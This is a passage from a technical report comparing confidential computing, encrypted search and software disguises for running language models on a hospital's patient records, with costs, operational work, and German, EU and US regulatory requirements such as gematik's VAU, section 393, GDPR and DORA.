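| Model | Rate per GPU, normal | Rate per GPU, confidential | GPUs needed, normal | GPUs needed, confidential |
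|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.54 | 1.32 | 65 | 76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.01 | 0.84 | 100 | 120 |

For Qwen, making up a 17% loss requires 20% more GPUs, because the added GPUs are slower too. Chrapek and colleagues give a price of about $30,000 for a similar H100, so the 11 extra GPUs for Mistral would cost around $330,000, not including servers and electricity.

The company also needs spare capacity. With 32 requests in progress, the typical wait for Qwen's first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because only the confidential GPU had reached its limit. If the company planned to use 70% of each GPU's capacity, it would need 93 GPUs for Mistral in normal mode and 109 in confidential mode.

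Software could change the cost more than that. At full load, Mistral would need 67 GPUs with a 3% loss, as in a well-configured system, and 100 with a 35% loss, as with standard SGLang.

A single hospital operates far below this scale. If 2,000 doctors each ask ten questions in an eight-hour day, they send an average of 0.7 requests a second. One confidential H100 could handle that with either model, and the hospital would want a second for busy periods and breakdowns. It would probably rent the same two GPUs in normal mode, so the main effect of running in confidential mode is slightly slower answers. The larger expense is likely to be its engineers' time.

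### Keeping a confidential system running

Microsoft lists only one family of confidential GPU machines and one operating system for them, Ubuntu 22.04. Customers can't resize a machine and have to build their own failover, which moves work to another machine when one breaks down.

Someone also has to keep records of everything that affects attestation. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists BIOS and GPU firmware versions, the host's kernel, image hashes, launch commands, key policies and test results, with an owner for each. The hospital has to coordinate all of this if it builds the system itself, while renting leaves much of the hardware work to the provider.

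Updates show why this takes so much time. To install a security fix for the Linux kernel, the hospital's engineers have to:

1. build the new image twice and check that the results match
2. calculate the new measurement and add it to the key broker's approved list
3. start new machines and move the doctors' requests to them
4. stop the old machines and remove the old measurement

If they forget the second step, the new machines get no keys. If they forget the last part of the fourth step, a malicious host can start the old version and exploit the flaw they have just fixed. Firmware updates require similar work because the provider may install a version that the broker doesn't yet accept.

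A healthy system can also be stopped by failed attestation if a reference value or some revocation data has expired, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. NVIDIA warns in its operations guide that if software clears the GPU's "ready" setting after attestation, the only fix is to reset the whole virtual machine. In *EnclaveX*, attesting the processor and the GPU took only 1.2 seconds, with the verifier on the same server.

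Faults are harder to investigate without access from the host or the usual GPU profiling tools. The hospital's engineers can reproduce most problems on a test machine with invented patient records, but a fault that appears only with real ones may take much longer to find.

An outside review adds to the cost. Trail of Bits put 12 weeks of work into auditing WhatsApp's Private Processing. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed the service and concluded that full transparency would require all its files to be open source and covered by attestation. Few hospitals could manage such a review alone, so a managed service may be the realistic choice, even though the hospital must then trust more of someone else's code.

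### Keeping a disguise running

Software disguises avoid all this work, and AloePri barely slows the model. The costs come from the weights and the keys.

AloePri needs a separate altered copy of the model for each customer, which only that customer can use. Suppose ten hospitals each use a tenth of a server's capacity. With an ordinary model, or one in a CVM whose code they all approve, they could share one copy and the server could process their prompts together. With AloePri, the provider has to keep ten copies loaded or keep switching between them. A copy of a model like DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus is 1.3 terabytes, so it would take 17 H100s just to hold it in memory.

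Every program that sends a question needs the secret vocabulary, and anyone who steals it can read all the prompts the operator has stored. If the hospital suspects a theft, it has to prepare a new model and upload it. Preparing the model takes about eight hours for DeepSeek, and uploading it at one gigabit a second would take almost three more.

Changing the key for a search index is easier, and for an archive of a million embeddings it would take one evening. At the speed Ye and colleagues reported for ppRAG, re-encrypting the embeddings would take about seven minutes, and the upload would be about 6 gigabytes. The hospital has to keep the original embeddings or recompute them, and the provider has to rebuild the index while the old one is still in use.

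### Owning the machines, or relying on a promise

The hospital could avoid the cloud operator by buying its own servers. The workload above would need two H100s, which would cost about $60,000, plus the server, electricity, spare parts and people to look after them. That could well be cheaper than the engineering for a confidential system, if a small model is good enough. A model that needs 17 GPUs would cost half a million dollars in GPUs alone, and they would sit idle most nights.

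Owning the machines doesn't protect against the hospital's own administrators or an intruder in its network, and many hospitals are worse at security than a large cloud company. It also limits the choice of model because, according to NVIDIA, leading AI companies protect their models by offering them only through their own cloud services. NVIDIA's design uses confidential computing to run such a model on the customer's own machines while keeping its weights secret from the customer, in this case the hospital.

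The other simple choice is a contract in which the provider promises not to keep the hospital's data. This costs almost nothing to set up, works with any model the provider offers and slows nothing down. If the provider keeps the promise, an intruder who breaks in next year won't find last year's prompts. But an intruder or a dishonest administrator can still copy prompts as they arrive. The hospital can't check whether the provider deletes the data, and it should read the contract's exceptions carefully, particularly those for abuse monitoring and legal orders.

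Such a contract may be enough for low-risk questions, but the hospital would be relying entirely on the provider's security and honesty to protect Anna Weber's records.

### The approaches side by side

*V3DB* (2026) uses a separate method to prove that a search was done correctly, which the software disguises can't do. The method relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The server publicly commits to one version of the index. If a customer challenges a result, the server produces a proof that it followed the agreed search method on that version, and the customer can check the proof in milliseconds. This would catch a provider that left out the letter about the bleed, as long as the search should have found it. The server still sees the embeddings, so the method doesn't hide them from the operator.

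The slowdowns below come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful:

| Approach | Who is trusted | Attacker resisted | Proof of correct execution | Hardware needed | Slowdown | Work to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own machines | Its own staff and suppliers | A cloud operator | None, but the hospital controls the machines | Its own servers and GPUs | None | High: purchase, staff and repairs |
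| A promise not to keep data | The provider and its staff | Someone who breaks in after deletion | None; audits at most | Any | None | Low: a contract |
| CVM with a confidential GPU | The chip makers, whoever holds the server, and the approved code | A malicious host without physical access, once known flaws are fixed | Attestation of the software, but not of each answer | Recent processors and GPUs | From about 1% to 63% of throughput | High: images, measurements, key broker and updates |
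| Disguised model, such as AloePri | Nobody else, if the disguise holds | A curious server with limited means | None | Any GPU | 3–5% per token | Medium: open weights and a private copy |
| Disguised search index, such as ppRAG | Nobody else, if the disguise holds | A curious server without matching originals | None, unless the hospital adds a proof | Any | Little for the server, but more results to download | Medium: tuning and key changes |
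| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody else, for secrecy | An operator who can read everything on the server | None by itself | A GPU and a lot of memory | Minutes per token | Very high: specialist software |
| Multiparty computation | Several companies not to collude | Each curious server separately | None in the basic protocols | Separate servers with a fast network | Minutes for a small model | Very high: specialist software and several providers |
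| TEE with ordinary GPUs, such as GELO | The TEE's maker, and the mask | A curious operator | Attestation of the TEE only | A few confidential machines and many ordinary ones | 5.5 times slower in GELO's prototype | Very high: research software |
| Encrypted search with the model in a CVM | The encryption for the archive, and the chip makers for each prompt | For the archive, a curious search server; for prompts, the same as a CVM | Attestation of the CVM only | An ordinary server and a confidential GPU | 1.3 to 8 seconds per search, plus the CVM's overhead | Very high: two systems to maintain |

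## Where a trusted execution environment is required

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) takes a lot of work to run, so the hospital will want to know whether it needs one. It might need a trusted execution environment (TEE) because nothing else protects the records well enough, because a law or technical standard requires one, or because a business partner insists. One of these reasons can apply without the others. For example, a hospital using an ordinary cloud server could satisfy most of the data protection rules below even though an administrator could still read Anna Weber's letters.

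### A test of technical need

Four questions settle most cases:

1. **Is whoever controls the machine a possible attacker?** This includes an intruder who takes control of it. If the answer is no, a TEE adds little.
2. **Might that attacker alter the computation?** The software disguises all assume a server that runs the agreed program.
3. **Must someone outside receive proof of what ran?** Attestation provides this for a whole pipeline, while a zero-knowledge proof like V3DB's covers only the search.
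4. **Are the model's weights secret from the data owner?** AloePri and ConjFormer need a client that holds the weights.

If the controller is a possible attacker and the answer to any of the later questions is yes, the organisation probably needs a TEE. Homomorphic encryption would also keep the data secret, but it is too slow for most uses and doesn't prove what ran. If the controller would read the data but not tamper with it, and nobody needs proof of what ran or has secret weights to protect, disguising the data might be enough, as long as little harm would result if someone broke the disguise later.

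| | Hospital's records on rented machines, open model | Secret model on a customer's servers | Public documents searched in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the controller a possible attacker? | Yes | Yes, for the model owner | No |
| Might it alter the computation? | Yes | Yes | Not relevant |
| Who needs proof? | The hospital, before it releases its keys | The model owner, before it releases the weights | Nobody |
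| Are the weights secret from the data owner? | No | Yes | No |
| Result | A TEE, unless the hospital buys its own machines | A TEE, unless the model stays with its owner | No TEE |

A TEE is hardest to replace when a secret model runs on a customer's servers, but its protection is also weakest there. The customer has the server in its own building and has plenty of time to attach a board like DDRop's to the memory, an attack that AMD and Intel don't promise to stop. A model owner who can't accept that risk has to keep the weights on its own machines. The hospital would then have to send its questions there, which brings back its original problem.

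For Fraunhofer SIT's *Sicherheitsanalyse der ePA für alle*, a security review of Germany's electronic patient record, researchers indexed public specifications and had a language model answer questions about them. The specifications come from gematik, the company that sets the technical rules for Germany's digital health network. Because they are public, a thief would gain little from the index. The questions could be more sensitive, since they might show which weakness the researchers were investigating. This would matter only if the system ran on someone else's machines. Private information retrieval could then hide which passages the researchers wanted, but the language model would still need protection.

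### Germany's electronic patient record

Of the rules covered here, only gematik's require a TEE outright, under the German term *Vertrauenswürdige Ausführungsumgebung* (VAU). On gematik's developer blog, Kurtze (2025) describes the VAU as a technical measure that lets a server process records in plaintext without giving the operator's employees access. gematik's *Fachkonzept elektronische Patientenakte für alle* (17 September 2025) sets the aim of keeping out even an insider with the highest access rights.

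The detailed duties in gematik's *Spezifikation Dokumentenverwaltung ePA* (2023), dated 21 June 2023, applied to an earlier version of the record. Each uses the word "MUSS" (must). The VAU had to:

- separate its work from all the provider's other processing
- detect altered software and refuse to run it
- prevent the provider from tampering with the hardware
- ensure "mit technischen Mitteln" (by technical means) that nobody, including the provider, could reach the machine's physical interfaces while it processed medical data
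- allow physical access only once nobody could extract user data from the hardware

These clauses don't name a processor technology. They also define the protected area more broadly than a chip maker would, including the physical and organisational conditions around the machine. For example, an operator might use a cabinet that cuts the power before its door opens.

gematik's *Grobkonzept ePA für alle* (2023), a draft from December 2023 for the present record, adds attestation and key release. The keys are in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. A doctor's access works as follows:

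1. When the VAU starts, it sends the HSM evidence of its software and hardware. The HSM refuses access unless both are on a list that the operator can change only in a joint process with gematik.
2. The doctor logs in, and the HSM receives proof of her identity and a signed permission for one patient's record.
3. If the two match, the HSM derives that patient's key from a master key and the patient's insurance number, and sends it to the VAU over a secure channel.
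4. The VAU encrypts the data before storing them outside, and deletes the key when it closes.

This is stricter than the hospital's key broker, which gives an approved machine the key to the whole archive. An attacker who broke into the VAU should get only the records of patients whose doctors were using the system. The hospital could copy this by giving each patient a separate index. That would work for a question about one patient, such as Anna Weber, but not for one about every patient on warfarin.

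The draft also requires technical measures that protect the data even from someone with physical access to the hardware. An SEV-SNP machine wouldn't meet this requirement without further protection.

Fraunhofer SIT's threat model shows why the physical rules matter. The institute rated the operator's employees as highly relevant attackers because they have both physical and remote access. It assumed they had medium technical skill and little money, but an attack board that costs less than $200 is within their reach. It also rated the software maker's employees as highly relevant, since they could build in a back door that attestation wouldn't reveal. After consulting gematik, the institute left government attacks out of its analysis, so the review offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a foreign intelligence service.

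Cryptography alone can't satisfy gematik's rules, because the 2023 specification requires the record's operations to run inside a VAU. Germany's older record relied more on encryption. The patient's device or the doctor's connection equipment encrypted each document before upload, and the VAU handled the metadata. According to gematik, the server therefore couldn't search the documents. To find one by its contents, a doctor's system would have had to decrypt the whole record. Transfers to a new insurer or for research also depended on the patient's app.

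gematik dropped this layer of encryption because it considered the VAU mature and widely accepted. The server can now search and check documents, but a flaw in the VAU could expose their contents, where before it should have exposed only the metadata.

The VAU requirement covers the central record system and certain other parts of the health network. For example, gematik's *Sicherheitsnachweis Highspeed-Konnektor* (2024) lists the VAU among the functions that examiners must test in a data-centre device that connects medical institutions to that network. The requirement doesn't cover a retrieval system that a hospital builds for its own letters.

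### Section 393 and the cloud certificate

A German hospital's cloud system is more likely to fall under section 393 of Social Code Book V, which has applied since 1 July 2024. In the translation by the law firm SMP, healthcare providers may process health data in a cloud "provided that the requirements of paragraphs 2 to 4" are met. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, summarises the main ones:

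- The processing takes place in Germany, elsewhere in the European Economic Area, or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate.
- The company that processes the data has an establishment in Germany.
- It has a current certificate under C5, the German information security office's catalogue of cloud security controls.
- The hospital carries out the measures that the certificate's report assigns to customers.

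Until 30 June 2025, the provider needed only a Type 1 certificate, which covers the design of the controls at one point in time. Since then, it has needed a Type 2 certificate, for which auditors test whether the controls worked over a period.

In a draft ordinance, Germany's health ministry, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, described C5 as the binding security standard for healthcare. The final *Verordnung über gleichwertige Sicherheitsnachweise zum C5-Standard für Cloud-Computing-Dienste im Gesundheitswesen*, dated 19 March 2025, recognises certain other certificates as equivalent to C5.

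None of these duties requires a TEE, and using a TEE doesn't remove any of them. A hospital could comply with an ordinary server at a certified provider, but it would break the law by using an uncertified provider, even with a perfectly attested CVM. Disguising or encrypting the records probably wouldn't remove the duty either, because the hospital holds the secret that makes them readable and should assume they are still health data.

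Section 393 doesn't apply to treatment billed to private insurers, according to BVMed's *C5-Testat / § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), guidance from a medical technology association. BDPK (2026), an association of private hospitals, complained in June that regulators and companies interpret the section very differently, and asked lawmakers to clarify it. A hospital should therefore get its regulator's view before signing a long contract.

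### Secure processing environments for research

Article 73 of the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, requires a "secure processing environment" for the secondary use of health data, such as research and policymaking. The term is easy to confuse with "trusted execution environment". *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments*, by Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2025), quotes the legal definition from the EU's Data Governance Act: "the physical or virtual environment and organisational means to ensure compliance with Union law".

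The definition doesn't name any technology. A secure processing environment is mainly meant to restrict the researcher, whereas a TEE keeps out the machine's operator. BfArM, Germany's medicines regulator, explains on its page *Secure Processing Environments (SPEs)* that data stay inside the environment and researchers can process only what their project needs. BfArM adds that Germany's Health Data Use Act explicitly requires such environments for linking health data for research.

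An operator could build a secure processing environment on CVMs, or use encrypted computation for part of the work, but would still have to control what researchers take out. The detailed requirements may become stricter when the European Commission sets binding specifications. Lehväslaiho and colleagues wrote their draft, dated 12 September 2025, to inform those specifications, and deliberately prioritised functions over particular technologies. Article 73 doesn't apply to the doctor's question about Anna Weber, because the question is part of her treatment.

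### General privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" for the risk. Article 32 lists encryption and pseudonymisation as examples and lets organisations consider the state of the art and the cost. Ways to comply include a TEE, cryptography and, for suitable risks, disguising the data. A hospital that sent records to a cloud without protecting them during processing would have to argue that its other measures were enough. That argument could become harder to make as confidential virtual machines become cheaper and more common.

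Cryptography has an advantage when data leave the EU. In its June 2021 recommendations, the European Data Protection Board couldn't envisage an effective technical safeguard for cases where a provider needs plaintext in a country whose authorities have excessive powers to obtain data. It accepted multiparty computation under certain conditions, including that the authorities can't gather all the shares. A TEE falls somewhere between these two cases, because the processor works on plaintext but the provider doesn't hold the key.

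The US HIPAA Security Rule, issued in 2003, is just as flexible. It classifies encryption as "addressable", which means a hospital must use it where that is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise, the hospital must document why not and adopt an equivalent measure if one is reasonable. In January 2025 the US health department proposed making encryption mandatory for data at rest and in transit, but not for data in use.

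### Banks and encryption in use

EU financial rules do mention data in use. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 gives the technical details. Article 6 of that regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 6 Encryption and cryptographic controls*, requires companies to have a policy with rules for "the encryption of data in use, where necessary". If a company can't encrypt data in use, it must process the data in a "separated and protected environment" or take equivalent measures.

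The regulation's introduction (EUR-Lex) ties the duty to a risk assessment and acknowledges that encrypting data in use is complex. In December 2025, a software supplier asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, whether DORA requires encryption of data in memory (*3476*, 2025). EIOPA rejected the question, saying that Article 6 is already clear.

Homomorphic encryption fits the words "encryption of data in use" most literally. A CVM encrypts memory but decrypts data inside the processor, so a lawyer might prefer to call it a separated and protected environment. A CVM should be acceptable under either description. A bank that used AloePri would have to argue that the disguise is an equivalent measure, which would be hard while the main evidence is its designers' own tests.

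The German banking association Bankenverband argues for a looser reading in its *Position paper on the implementation of DORA’s Encryption in Use requirement* (2025). It says that HSMs already provide the separated environment and that a strict duty would hamper the use of AI. The HSM argument is convincing for payment keys, which can stay inside the device, but not for a retrieval system, because an HSM can't run a language model and the customer's documents would still be in ordinary memory.

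| Rule | Does it demand a TEE? | Could cryptography or a disguise satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| gematik's VAU | Yes, with physical protection as well | No |
| Section 393 | No; it demands a certificate and sets locations | Neither replaces the certificate |
| European Health Data Space, Article 73 | No; the definition leaves the technology open | In part, alongside controls on researchers |
| GDPR, Article 32 | No; it demands suitable security | Yes, if appropriate to the risk |
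| HIPAA Security Rule | No; it demands suitable security | Yes, if the risk analysis supports it |
| DORA, Article 6 of the delegated regulation | No; a protected environment is one option | Cryptography yes; a disguise only as an equivalent measure |

### When a model owner or customer insists

A company can demand a TEE where the law doesn't. For owners of valuable models, a common reference is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

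| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

From SL3 upwards, the company's own administrators are possible attackers, so the company may need a TEE even in its own data centre. Nevo and colleagues recommend confidential computing to protect weights in use, along with measures such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. These recommendations are binding only on companies that adopt them.

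The AI laboratories' published commitments mostly set security goals without requiring a particular method. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop most thieves, though not the most sophisticated, and described measures such as two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark. OpenAI came closer to requiring a TEE in May 2024, when it called for GPUs that prove their identity before they receive the key to a model's weights, but it presented this as a goal for research and investment, not a condition for running its models.

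Cryptography or a disguise could in principle meet goals like these, but encrypted inference is too slow for a large model, and the Collapse attack recovered most of the value of fine-tuned weights that published methods had disguised. A model owner that lets its weights run on a hospital's servers will therefore probably insist on a TEE.

The hospital can also set its own requirements, but it should word them carefully. A provider could meet a clause that requires only "confidential computing" with an AWS Nitro Enclave, which still requires the hospital to trust Amazon. The contract should state whom the hardware must keep out, whether that includes people with physical access, and who checks the attestation before anyone releases a key.
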